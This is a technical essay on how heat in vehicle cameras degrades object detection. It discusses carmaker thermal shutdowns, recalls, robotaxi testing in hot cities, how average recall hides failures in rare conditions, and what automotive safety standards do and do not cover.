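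The temperatures, heated parts, light levels and processing options give 60 combinations. If the experimenters compared all of them, a few would look harmful by chance, so they should choose the main comparison in advance, for example 25 °C against 105 °C under headlamps with the ISP corrections on.

Measuring false alarms takes a larger sample because they are rarer. If a detector produces none in 2,000 independent pictures, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.15% per picture. At 30 frames per second, that would be about one false alarm every 22 seconds. The experimenters could add many pictures of empty streets with little effort, because nobody would have to draw boxes around objects in them.

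A test of one camera, however large, gives results for that camera only. Oh and colleagues found large differences in dark signal between chips of one design from different factories, and Jakab and colleagues point out that focus varies from unit to unit. A carmaker would need chamber tests of several cameras of each model before using the results to set a temperature limit.

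## What vehicles in use show about hot cameras

Several carmakers' driver-assistance cameras shut down when they get too hot, and emergency braking or lane keeping can stop working until the cameras cool. These shutdowns show that cameras in ordinary use reach the temperature limits their makers have set, but not how well detectors work just below those limits. Recalls, complaints and robotaxi service provide little evidence about this. No public report appears to establish that heat in a camera made a car miss an object.

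### What the driver sees

After a Honda has been parked in the summer sun for hours, its dashboard may show a message that some driver-assistance systems cannot operate because the camera is too hot. Honda's *Front Sensor Camera*, an instruction page for owners, recommends cooling the cabin, pointing the defroster at the camera and starting to drive, because driving cools the windscreen. The driver therefore begins the trip without the affected systems. To avoid a shutdown, owners can park in the shade or with the front of the car facing away from the sun. Covering the camera with a reflective sunshade would concentrate heat on it.

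Automatic shutdown in response to heat is at least a decade old. Honda's *2014 Accord Coupe Owner's Manual* describes a collision warning that turns itself off when hot, keeps an indicator lit and turns back on when conditions improve.

Other carmakers give more detail about what stops working. General Motors' *Forward Collision System Unavailable Message In High Ambient Temperatures* (2024) is a bulletin for dealers whose customers ask about that message. Nissan's *Lane Camera Over Temperature DTC Stored* (2022) is a similar bulletin about a fault code the car stores for mechanics. The table also draws on owner's manuals for the electric Nissan Leaf and for Subaru's EyeSight, which uses a pair of cameras behind the windscreen.

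| Car | What triggers the shutdown | What stops |
|---|---|---|
| Cadillac Escalade, 2021–2024 | Inside of the camera above 85 °C | Adaptive cruise control and Super Cruise, which allows hands-free driving |
| Nissan Leaf, 2025 | Cabin above about 40 °C in direct sun | Emergency braking, emergency lane assistance, traffic sign recognition |
| Nissan Rogue, Sentra and Pathfinder, 2020–2022 | Excessive heat in the cabin or around the camera | Emergency braking, lane warning, steering assistance, all cruise control and other functions |
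| Subaru with EyeSight, 2016 | Camera outside its temperature range | All of EyeSight |

In all these cars, the functions normally return by themselves after the camera cools, though Nissan says the driver sometimes has to stop in a safe place and restart the engine. Toyota tells owners to cool a hot front camera with the air conditioning, after which the message disappears and the system works again.

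The two temperatures in the table apply to different places, the cabin and the inside of the camera. On a mild day in Colorado, the parked Cadillac's cabin was well above Nissan's figure, and its windscreen was 41 °C hotter than the outside air. General Motors reports that shutdowns typically follow parking in direct sun at more than 38 °C. If the windscreen were again 41 °C hotter than the air, it would reach 79 °C, and the camera's own heat could add the 6 °C needed to reach the camera temperature in the table once the driver started the car. A Leaf whose cabin warmed as much as the Cadillac's could lose emergency braking on a much milder day.

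### Detection just below the limit

A shutdown shows what temperature limit the maker set, but detection may already have been impaired one degree below it. If dark current doubles every 7.2 °C, a sensor has only 9% less dark current at 84 °C than at 85 °C, so the image doesn't change abruptly at an 85 °C limit.

General Motors says the camera shuts down to protect itself, but a limit that prevents damage could be well above or well below the temperature at which a detector starts to miss pedestrians. Nissan's warning in the Leaf is closer to a statement about performance, because it means the sensor "can no longer function reliably". But the manual gives no detection results, so owners can't tell whether Nissan tested the detector or only the electronics.

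Where the camera measures its temperature also matters. Texas Instruments warns that thermometers inside chips measure the circuit board's temperature very inaccurately, and recommends a separate one. If General Motors applies the 85 °C limit to the board, the silicon may be much hotter. If it were 20 °C hotter than the board, it would reach 105 °C, the temperature at which the Samsung sensor that Yoo and colleagues tested had a lowest SNR of 25 decibels. The Cadillac's sensor may be better or worse, but its camera could plausibly produce noticeably noisy images without triggering a warning.

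A camera can also spend more time hot and working than it spends switched off. Suppose it starts at 95 °C and cools towards 45 °C, so that after t minutes

temperature = 45 + 50 × exp(−t / 10)

The camera would cool to 85 °C and restart after about 2 minutes, then take another 10 minutes to cool to 60 °C. At the restart, its dark current would be about 11 times as high as at 60 °C. The cooling rate is an assumption, but Nissan tells mechanics to let an overheated camera cool for at least 10 minutes, which suggests a similar timescale.

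Some carmakers acknowledge that heat may affect a system that is still running. Kia warns in *Limitations of Forward Collision-Avoidance Assist* that the function may work abnormally or operate unexpectedly when the area around the camera is hot or cold. Toyota lists high and low ambient temperatures among many situations in which its sensors may not work properly, along with manhole covers, guardrails and narrow vehicles. These warnings are too broad to count as evidence of a measured fall in accuracy, and Toyota's also covers radar.

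### Losing assistance or risking errors

Whether a shutdown makes a car safer depends partly on which features it switches off. Suppose that ten emergencies occur over many thousands of hot drives. If the camera stays on, automatic braking handles eight of them but also brakes 20 times for no reason. If the camera shuts down, the system never brakes. Keeping the camera on does less harm if an unnecessary stop is, on average, less than 0.4 times (8/20) as harmful as an emergency that the system fails to handle. Many unnecessary stops happen with nobody close behind, so impaired emergency braking could well be better than none.

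The case for shutting down a hot camera is stronger for hands-free driving, because the driver relies on the system continuously and may need several seconds to respond when it misses a lane line or a stationary car. A clear warning at the start of the trip that the system is unavailable leaves the driver in control from the beginning. But one camera often serves both hands-free driving and emergency braking, so shutting it down completely disables both.

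A warning also helps only if the driver notices it. A driver who tries to switch on adaptive cruise control will find out immediately that it isn't available. Emergency braking doesn't activate on most trips, so the driver learns that it is off only from a light or message. Toyota cautions that outside noise or the audio system can make warning buzzers hard to hear. The carmakers don't report how many drivers notice a heat warning or remember it later in the trip.

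### What recalls and complaints miss

In March 2026 Ford recalled 849,310 Bronco and Edge vehicles because the rear-view camera picture could disappear in a hot cabin. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26V124* (2026), which Ford filed with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, the fault was in the electronic module that runs the central touchscreen, not in the camera. The module sits close to air ducts and the audio unit. In sustained heat it can reach 105 °C and shut down for up to five minutes, leaving the screen blank.

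Ford's engineers discovered the problem in November 2025, when data sent back by the cars showed an elevated rate of shutdowns. They confirmed it with road tests, thermal chambers and interviews with drivers of company-leased cars. Three months later, Ford knew of no accidents or injuries, and of no warranty claims or owner complaints to the regulator that it could attribute to the fault. Owners would be even less likely to complain about a detector that recognised a pedestrian half a second late than about a blank screen.

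Ford treated its shutdown as a safety defect and conceded that the software could have notified drivers more directly. General Motors calls its camera's shutdown "normal operation", and Nissan suggests telling customers that the car is "operating as intended". US law requires new cars to show a rear-view image, which may help explain the difference. Recall counts therefore depend on how a company and the regulator classify a shutdown, as well as how often it happens.

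The number of shutdowns is an imperfect measure of heat. Subaru's *EyeSight Reprogramming Files* (2023), a bulletin for Forester mechanics, reports that in some cars from 2022 and 2023, the camera's built-in cooling fan stopped working after the camera had been idle in hot, humid conditions. The remedy was new software that detects the fault more precisely, so the old software may have reported some faults wrongly. A camera with a stopped fan would reach its temperature limit in weather that another camera of the same model could tolerate.

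Some recalls that mention a hot camera are unrelated to image quality. *Heating element may overheat on front camera* (2023) cites a fire risk in 19 Audi Q7s, in which a software mismatch could overheat the element that warms the windscreen in front of the camera.

Complaint counts don't show how common a problem is unless they are divided by the number of cars on the road. If owners file 40 complaints about a model with 400,000 cars on the road and 10 about a model with 50,000, the second model has fewer complaints but twice the rate, at one per 5,000 cars instead of one per 10,000. Even these rates ignore how many hours each model spends in strong sun.

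Owners also complain about problems they notice, so a camera that shuts down at 75 °C would probably attract more complaints than one that keeps running to 95 °C, even if the second missed more pedestrians. Warranty records omit shutdowns that a dealer explains as normal, because the dealer makes no repair. Nissan instructs mechanics to erase the stored fault code once the camera has cooled, which removes one of the few records of the shutdown.

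### Robotaxis in hot cities

Robotaxis, which carry passengers without a driver, operate through the summer in several of the world's hottest cities. Xia (2026), in *Letter from Mideast*, describes a ride through Dubai on a sweltering afternoon in a car from Baidu's Apollo Go service. The car stopped at red lights and yielded to pedestrians. A single successful ride shows that the service can run in such weather, but not how often its cameras miss objects. A Baidu manager told Xia that Chinese companies had adapted their systems to the local climate, without explaining how.

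Summer temperatures in Abu Dhabi often exceed 40 °C and can top 50 °C, and the Chinese news outlet Jiemian reports that the heat affects sensors and batteries. It gives no measurements and doesn't specify which sensors, which could be robotaxis' cameras, laser scanners or radar.

Amazon's robotaxi company Zoox announced in March 2026 that it would test in Phoenix and Dallas. A small number of converted SUVs would map the cities under manual control, then drive themselves with a safety driver on board (Insurance Journal, 2026). In a statement quoted by Electrek (2026), Zoox named Phoenix's extreme heat and dust as conditions for testing its sensors and batteries. The announcement covered only plans, so it provides no test results.

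Waymo has tested in heat for much longer. Waymo (2017) took its self-driving minivans to Death Valley, where one of its thermal engineers pointed out that the self-driving equipment adds its own heat. Waymo (2024) described its service as safe and reliable even in extreme heat. Waymo (2026) emphasised winter weather when it announced driverless operation with its sixth-generation system. The company says the system's new 17-megapixel image sensor offers "exceptional thermal stability across automotive conditions", in a description reproduced in CleanTechnica's *6th Generation Waymo Driver Launches into Life* (2026). This description gives no temperature, noise level or detection rate, so outsiders can't compare the claim with the laboratory results for other sensors.

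Good results from Waymo might not apply to ordinary cars. According to a public-education page about Waymo, the company's vehicles have a special cooling system that lets them operate at very high temperatures. In an ordinary car, a camera behind the windscreen usually depends on the cabin's air conditioning, which is off while the car is parked.

Axios (2026) reports that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found fewer crashes for Waymo's robotaxis than for human drivers, with a significantly lower rate in Phoenix. The forecast there on the day of the report was 109 °F (43 °C). The comparison is good evidence of the service's overall safety in a hot city, but crash rates averaged over all hours and seasons can hide a problem that occurs only when cameras are hot. The vehicles' other sensors may also detect objects that the cameras miss.

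Even a large effect of heat on crashes could be hard to detect. Suppose that robotaxis crash once per million miles, their cameras are hot for 2% of those miles, and heat doubles the crash rate during the hot miles. Over 10 million miles, the expected number of crashes rises only from 10 to 10.2. Even if analysts could identify the hot miles, they would need about 12 million of them, out of 600 million miles in total, for an 80% chance of detecting the doubling.

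Robotaxi companies suspend service in weather they consider dangerous. Waymo paused service in six southern cities in May 2026 because of storms and floods, and AccuWeather's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* (2026) also reports a recall of nearly 3,800 vehicles after one drove into floodwater in San Antonio. Anyone can see a stranded or floating car, but if heat delayed a detection and the car still stopped in time, the delay would appear only in the company's own logs.

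### Tracing a missed object to heat

Crash reports rarely record the temperature of a camera's sensor. Even on a hot day, air conditioning may have cooled the camera before the crash. Hot days also bring glare and hard shadows, which can cause a detector to miss objects even when the camera is cool. To attribute a missed pedestrian to heat, investigators would need the sensor's temperature, the recorded image, and a test showing that the same detector finds the pedestrian when a cool camera records a similar scene.

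Cars already collect some of this information. Mechanics can read the Subaru camera's temperature through a diagnostic tool, and Ford found its overheating modules remotely. For each vehicle the radar tracks ahead, a carmaker could also log the camera's temperature and the distance at which the camera first recognises that vehicle. If the distance were consistently shorter in the first minutes after a hot start, heat would be a likely cause. Analysts would have to compare drives with similar light and traffic, because cars that have just left a sunny car park also tend to be on slower, more crowded streets.

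## Why accuracy measured in normal conditions can overstate safety

A detector can miss four times as many objects when its camera is hot and still have almost the same average accuracy, because hot images are rare in test sets. They are also seldom labeled as hot, which makes the extra misses hard to measure separately. The danger depends largely on how long the misses last, because tracking software can bridge brief misses but can't recover a pedestrian the detector never finds. Standards cover the chip, the image and the safety process, but carmakers decide how many objects a detector must find at a given temperature.

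### How the average absorbs extra misses

Overall recall is the recall in each condition, weighted by the share of objects seen in that condition:

overall recall = share hot × recall hot + share cool × recall cool

Suppose a detector finds 95% of objects when the camera is cool and 80% when it is hot. Its miss rate in the heat is 20% instead of 5%.

| Share of objects seen hot | Overall recall | Misses per 10,000 objects | Misses in the heat |
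|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.00% | 500 | 0 |
| 1% | 94.85% | 515 | 20 |
| 5% | 94.25% | 575 | 100 |
| 20% | 92.00% | 800 | 400 |

If the camera is hot for 1% of the objects in a test, recall falls by only 0.15 percentage points. In a test with 10,000 objects, chance typically shifts recall by about 0.2 points, so testers wouldn't notice the drop.

The average gives the correct total. Fifteen extra misses per 10,000 objects is a rise of 3%, which would be a small problem if heat affected all drivers equally and all misses did equal harm. But a commuter in Phoenix who parks in the open may be closer to the bottom row than to the second, and some misses do more harm than others. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) explains that safety engineers usually define risk as exposure times severity, while typical machine learning weights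 every example equally. Under the engineers' definition, a rare condition that makes the detector miss pedestrians can matter as much as a common one that makes it miss parked cars.

Weighting all objects equally can also make a detector look less safe than it is. Abrecht and colleagues point out that nearby objects usually matter more than distant ones. Noise and defocus cause the detector to miss distant objects first, so some of the drop in recall may come from objects the car doesn't yet need to react to.

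Overall recall understates the problem even more if heat mainly harms detection in the dark, as the physics suggests. If a fifth of the objects captured by a hot camera appear at night, those night objects make up 0.2% of the total. If recall for them dropped from 95% to 50%, overall recall would fall by only 0.09 percentage points.

### Why testers can't separate out the hot images

Testers could address this by calculating recall for hot images alone, but they would need the sensor's temperature for each image. Driving datasets often include the weather and time of day, but seldom the sensor's temperature. The weather is a poor substitute, because parking in the sun can heat a camera on a mild day and air conditioning can cool it on a hot one. If a raw recording includes the shielded pixels, testers might be able to estimate the temperature from the dark signal of those pixels, but finished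 images don't contain them.

Testing on images set aside from a dataset can't show how heat affects detection if the whole dataset came from cool cameras. Abrecht and colleagues at the parts maker Bosch call this kind of problem domain mismatch, which can arise from a different camera or different image processing as well as from different streets. When the test images differ from those the car will encounter, the test score no longer predicts performance on the road.

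Even a dataset with images taken in the heat can overstate a detector's accuracy in those conditions if frames from the same drive appear in both the training and test sets, because the detector is then tested on streets it was trained on. Cityscapes, a widely used set of street images, avoids this by assigning each city to only one set. Testers could likewise assign each drive recorded in the heat to only one set.

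The detector's confidence scores may not reveal the problem either. Abrecht and colleagues report that such scores are typically poorly calibrated, and that calibration gets worse on images unlike those in the training set.

### How little a perfect result proves

Suppose engineers do collect hot images, and the detector finds every object in them. If its true miss rate is p, the chance of finding all n independent objects is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest miss rate that is still plausible:

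upper limit on the miss rate ≈ 3 / n

If a detector misses none of 100 objects seen by a hot camera, its true miss rate could still be as high as 3%. Lowering that limit to 0.1% takes 3,000 such objects without a miss. If only 1% of objects in ordinary driving are seen by a hot camera, engineers would have to label about 300,000 objects to get that many. It would be much cheaper to park test cars in the sun, measure recall in the heat, and weight the result by the actual share of hot driving.

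Chip makers face the same limit. For its main environmental stress tests, the car industry's chip qualification standard, AEC-Q100, requires no failures among 231 chips, 77 from each of three production lots. If 1% of all chips were defective, a sample of this size would still pass about 10% of the time. Passing therefore shows with 90% confidence that no more than 1% are defective. NASA, which compared AEC-Q100 with military chip tests, notes that the sample is too small to judge failure rates in parts per million.

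Repeated images of the same pedestrian add little evidence, as in the chamber test. A pedestrian who is visible for three seconds appears in 90 frames at 30 frames per second. If the detector's results in those frames have a correlation of 0.5, they provide only as much evidence as

90 / (1 + 89 × 0.5) ≈ 2 independent frames

### Brief misses and lasting ones

Detectors with the same recall can fail to detect a pedestrian for very different lengths of time. Each detector in this table misses 20% of pedestrians per frame on average.

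| How the misses occur | Chance of missing a pedestrian in ten given frames in a row |
|---|---|
| Independently in each frame | 1 in 10 million |
| In runs, with a 90% chance that one miss follows another | 8% |
| The same fifth of pedestrians in every frame | 20% |

Ten frames last a third of a second, during which a car at 30 miles per hour (48 km/h) travels 4.5 metres.

A camera can stay hot for minutes, so the higher miss rate affects thousands of frames, but the detector doesn't necessarily keep missing the same pedestrian. Shot noise tends to scatter both misses and false alarms across separate frames, while defocus and a dark coat tend to make misses last longer. Fixed-pattern noise probably falls in between, because the pedestrian's image moves across it. There appear to be no published measurements of how long misses from a hot camera last.

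### When several cameras are hot at once

A second camera covering the same area adds less protection in the heat than its average accuracy suggests. Suppose two cameras miss objects independently. If each misses 5% of objects when cool, both miss the same object 0.25% of the time. If each misses 20% when hot, both miss the same object 4% of the time, which is 16 times as often. If the cameras were hot for 1% of the objects they encountered, those objects would account for about 14% of all joint misses.

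Even 4% may be too low, because it assumes that the cameras fail independently. A distant pedestrian in a dark coat is hard for both cameras to see. If both always missed the same objects, the joint miss rate would be 20%. Cameras behind the same windscreen, such as those in Subaru's two-camera system, are the most likely to be hot at the same time.

### What tracking and other sensors can catch

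A tracker is software that links detections from frame to frame. Suppose it accepts an object after three detections in a row. If misses are independent, this takes 3.3 frames on average at a recall of 95% and 4.8 frames at 80%. The difference is about 0.05 seconds, or 0.6 metres at 30 miles per hour, so quadrupling the miss rate would hardly affect braking in this case. Many trackers also keep an accepted object for several frames after the detector loses it.

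The tracker can compensate for missed detections only if the misses are brief. If the detector misses the same fifth of pedestrians in every frame, the tracker never receives a detection of them.

Radar and lidar (laser scanning) can help with lasting misses because they don't use the camera's pixels. How much they help depends on the rule for combining their outputs with the camera's. Suppose a radar misses 10% of objects, independently of the camera.

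| Rule for braking | Missed with a cool camera | Missed with a hot camera |
|---|---|---|
| Either sensor detects the object | 0.5% | 2% |
| Both sensors detect the object | 14.5% | 28% |

The first rule keeps misses low, though heat still quadruples them. The second prevents more false alarms but leaves the car more vulnerable to camera errors caused by heat. Radar may not fail entirely independently of the camera, since Toyota's warning about high temperatures covers both.

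Dark-signal correction and automatic shutdown also reduce the risk. But correction leaves shot noise in the image, and carmakers haven't published how well their detectors work just below the shutdown temperature.

### Whether the car could still stop

A fall in average precision doesn't necessarily change how a car brakes. What matters is whether the detector finds an object while the car can still stop. Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, built a test around this question at NIST, the US standards institute. They calculate

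stopping distance = s × r / 3.6 + s² / (250 × f)

where s is the speed in kilometres per hour, r the reaction time in seconds, f the friction between tyres and road, and the result is in metres. With a reaction time of one second and a friction of 0.75 for dry asphalt, a car needs 60 metres to stop from 83 km/h and 126 metres from 130 km/h. In the defocus test by Pandey and colleagues, recall fell below 0.5 beyond 60 metres. A loss at that distance would matter little on a city street but a great deal on a motorway.

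In the NIST test, a simulated car approached a stop sign at 30 miles per hour while five detectors, two YOLO versions and three transformers, searched the camera's images for the sign. The team averaged the detectors' confidence scores, counting any score below 0.20 as zero. To pass, the average had to reach 0.75 before the car was 25.55 metres from the sign, the car's stopping distance, and not fall below 0.75 after that.

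The first round covered 972 scenes, with three levels each of cloud, rain, fog, sun height and sun direction, and four degrees of obstruction. A second round of 1,056 scenes used harsher weather and more kinds of obstruction. Many scenes passed. Fog and a low sun had the largest effect among the weather conditions, and these three scenes failed:

| Scene | Average confidence at 25.55 m | When it reached 0.75 and stayed there |
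|---|---|---|
| Clear weather, ambulance partly hiding the sign | About 0 | Below 13.55 m |
| Rain at night, ambulance partly hiding the sign | About 0 | About 12.55 m |
| Heavy rain, fog and low sun, tree partly hiding the sign | 0.70 | About 8 m |

In the first scene, the car travelled 12 metres, or about 0.9 seconds, past the point where it should have started braking. In the third, confidence briefly rose above 0.75 at 19.55 metres and then dropped. Recall calculated over all frames wouldn't show whether a detection was late or intermittent, though either could disrupt braking.

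Vassilev and colleagues didn't vary the camera's temperature, but their results for low sun are one more reason to test hot cameras in dim light. Running the first round at three sensor temperatures would raise the number of scenes from 972 to 2,916. The team mapped weather conditions in pairs to find harmful combinations, and the same kind of map could plot sensor temperature against sun height.

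The results don't show how often a real car would fail to stop. The five detectors' average score can stay below 0.75 even when one of them clearly detects the sign, and the test didn't include tracking, radar or lidar. The team also drove a real test car in far fewer conditions and confirmed that bad conditions reduce performance.

Vassilev and colleagues treat disagreement between the detectors as a warning sign, but this sign can be missing when all the detectors have the same problem. After they altered the colour, contrast and texture of one stop sign, average confidence dropped to about 0.15 at 31.55 metres, and the detectors agreed more closely than before. Detectors that share a hot camera could also agree on a wrong answer, because they all receive the same noisy image.

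### What the standards cover

AEC-Q100 sorts chips into grades by the range of air temperatures in which they must work. The lower limit is −40 °C for every grade. The upper limit is 150 °C for grade 0, 125 °C for grade 1, 105 °C for grade 2 and 85 °C for grade 3. The AR0220 sensor's rated range matches grade 2. In a life test, grade 1 chips must run for 1,000 hours, about six weeks, at 125 °C. NASA (2023) cautions that passing a similar test doesn't necessarily prove that a chip will last as long as a particular use requires.

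ISO's *Road vehicles* (2023), part 4 of ISO 16750, applies to whole devices such as cameras. Each device's specification includes a maximum operating temperature, chosen from a list that runs from 65 °C to above 120 °C. The specification can also allow for hot soak, a temporary rise in temperature after the vehicle stops. The tests include constant heat, repeated heating and cooling, and simulated sunlight, for which the 2023 edition introduced a specific method. They show whether the device withstands these conditions. ISO now lists this edition for revision.

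The IEEE 2020 standard for automotive image quality, published in March 2025, gives camera makers and carmakers common methods for measuring properties such as flare, dynamic range, contrast, noise, resolution and colour (IEEE, 2025). *A review of IEEE P2020 noise metrics* (Skorka and Romanczyk, 2022) describes the noise tests in an earlier draft, which measure the dark signal, random noise, fixed-pattern noise and SNR under conditions adapted to the wide temperature range of car cameras. These tests can show that one hot sensor is noisier than another, but not how much noise a particular object detector can tolerate.

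Two further standards deal with safety. ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by hardware and software faults. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) explains that ISO 26262 wasn't designed for the performance limits of AI, which ISO 21448 addresses. *Road vehicles* (2022), the official text of ISO 21448, covers hazards caused by a system's insufficient specification or performance, even when nothing is broken.

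A hazard from a hot camera can fall under either ISO 26262 or ISO 21448. ASAM's *EVOLVING LANDSCAPES OF COLLABORATIVE TESTING FOR ADAS & AD* gives a damaged camera sensor as an example of a hazard outside ISO 21448. Permanent heat damage to a sensor would therefore fall under ISO 26262. Extra noise at 100 °C in a sensor rated for 125 °C is not a fault, so it falls under ISO 21448.

ISO 21448 requires carmakers to look for triggering conditions, which are circumstances that turn a weakness into an error. Its contents list includes a section on triggering conditions related to sensors. For heat, the chain could run as follows:

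1. **Triggering condition:** the car leaves a sunny car park at dusk with a hot camera.
2. **Weakness:** the detector learned only from cool images.
3. **Wrong output:** it misses a pedestrian.
4. **Hazardous behaviour:** the car doesn't brake.

Engineers can only test conditions they have thought of. The *CV-HAZOP Checklist*, a list of hazards for computer vision, can help them. Its first entry includes the false input that thermal noise or dark current can produce when no light reaches a sensor. Abrecht and colleagues explain that, for conditions nobody has thought of, ISO 21448 requires carmakers to show that the remaining risk is acceptable and to monitor their cars in use. That monitoring is unlikely to reveal a thermal problem if the cars don't record camera temperature.

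ISO/PAS 8800 adds guidance on AI in road vehicles, including how to derive safety requirements for an AI component and how to judge whether its data are good and complete enough. A carmaker could use it to justify collecting images from hot cameras if its engineers had identified heat as relevant.

| Standard | What passing or following it shows | What remains open for a hot camera |
|---|---|---|
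| AEC-Q100 | The chip survives and works | How noisy its images are |
| ISO 16750-4 | The device withstands heat and sunlight | Whether its images are good enough |
| IEEE 2020 | Measurements of image quality are comparable | How many objects a detector misses |
| ISO 21448 | The carmaker has analysed triggering conditions | Whether the analysis included heat |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | The carmaker has justified the AI's requirements and data | Whether the data include hot images |

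Suppose two carmakers buy the same camera, and at 105 °C one carmaker's detector finds 94% of pedestrians while the other's finds 70%. The camera would get the same results under the first three standards in both cases, because those tests don't involve the detector. The difference would appear only if the carmakers tested their detectors on images from a hot camera.

### From a list of faults to a requirement

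Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems*, propose a way to make such tests systematic. They start from the 30 disturbances to car cameras that Li and colleagues classified. Experts select those that matter for the task, give each one a few states, and note which tend to occur together. The example table has 22 disturbances in five groups. In it, temperature can be normal, low or high, and dark current can be normal or high.

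The next step is to list the possible combinations within each group. The three disturbances in the environment group are extreme temperature, with three states, and sensor saturation and low light, with two each. This gives 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 combinations, one of which is a hot camera in low light without saturation. The other groups have 72, 36, 108 and 24 combinations.

Each combination then becomes part of a safety requirement. In an example from Shahbeigi and colleagues, the detector must identify pedestrians on or near a crossing, in their correct position, when the car is 50 metres away and the camera is under a specified combination of conditions. A carmaker could no longer meet the requirement with a good average, because the detector would fail if it failed in the hot, dark combination, even if it passed in all the others.

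The proposal comes from a position paper, and the team hasn't yet tested a detector with it. To apply it to heat, engineers would have to replace "high" with a specific silicon temperature and decide what share of pedestrians the detector must find. The chamber test described earlier could help them choose the temperature.

The grouping also separates two related effects by placing dark current with differences between individual cameras and temperature with the environment. Neither group's combinations therefore include a hot camera whose chip also has unusually high dark current, although this is probably among the worst cases. The method also leaves out disturbances that only affect the frame rate or drop frames, so it would miss an overheated processor that skips images.

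Testing every combination of conditions is impractical. By the 3/n rule, showing that a detector misses no more than 1% of pedestrians takes about 300 independent pedestrians without a miss. The 12 environment combinations would need about 3,600 pedestrians, and the 252 combinations within the five groups would need about 75,600. Combining conditions across the groups gives about 81 million combinations, too many to test. Shahbeigi and colleagues leave the choice of which combinations to test first to future work. For heat, the first would be a hot camera in low light, followed by the same conditions with a chip that has high dark current.
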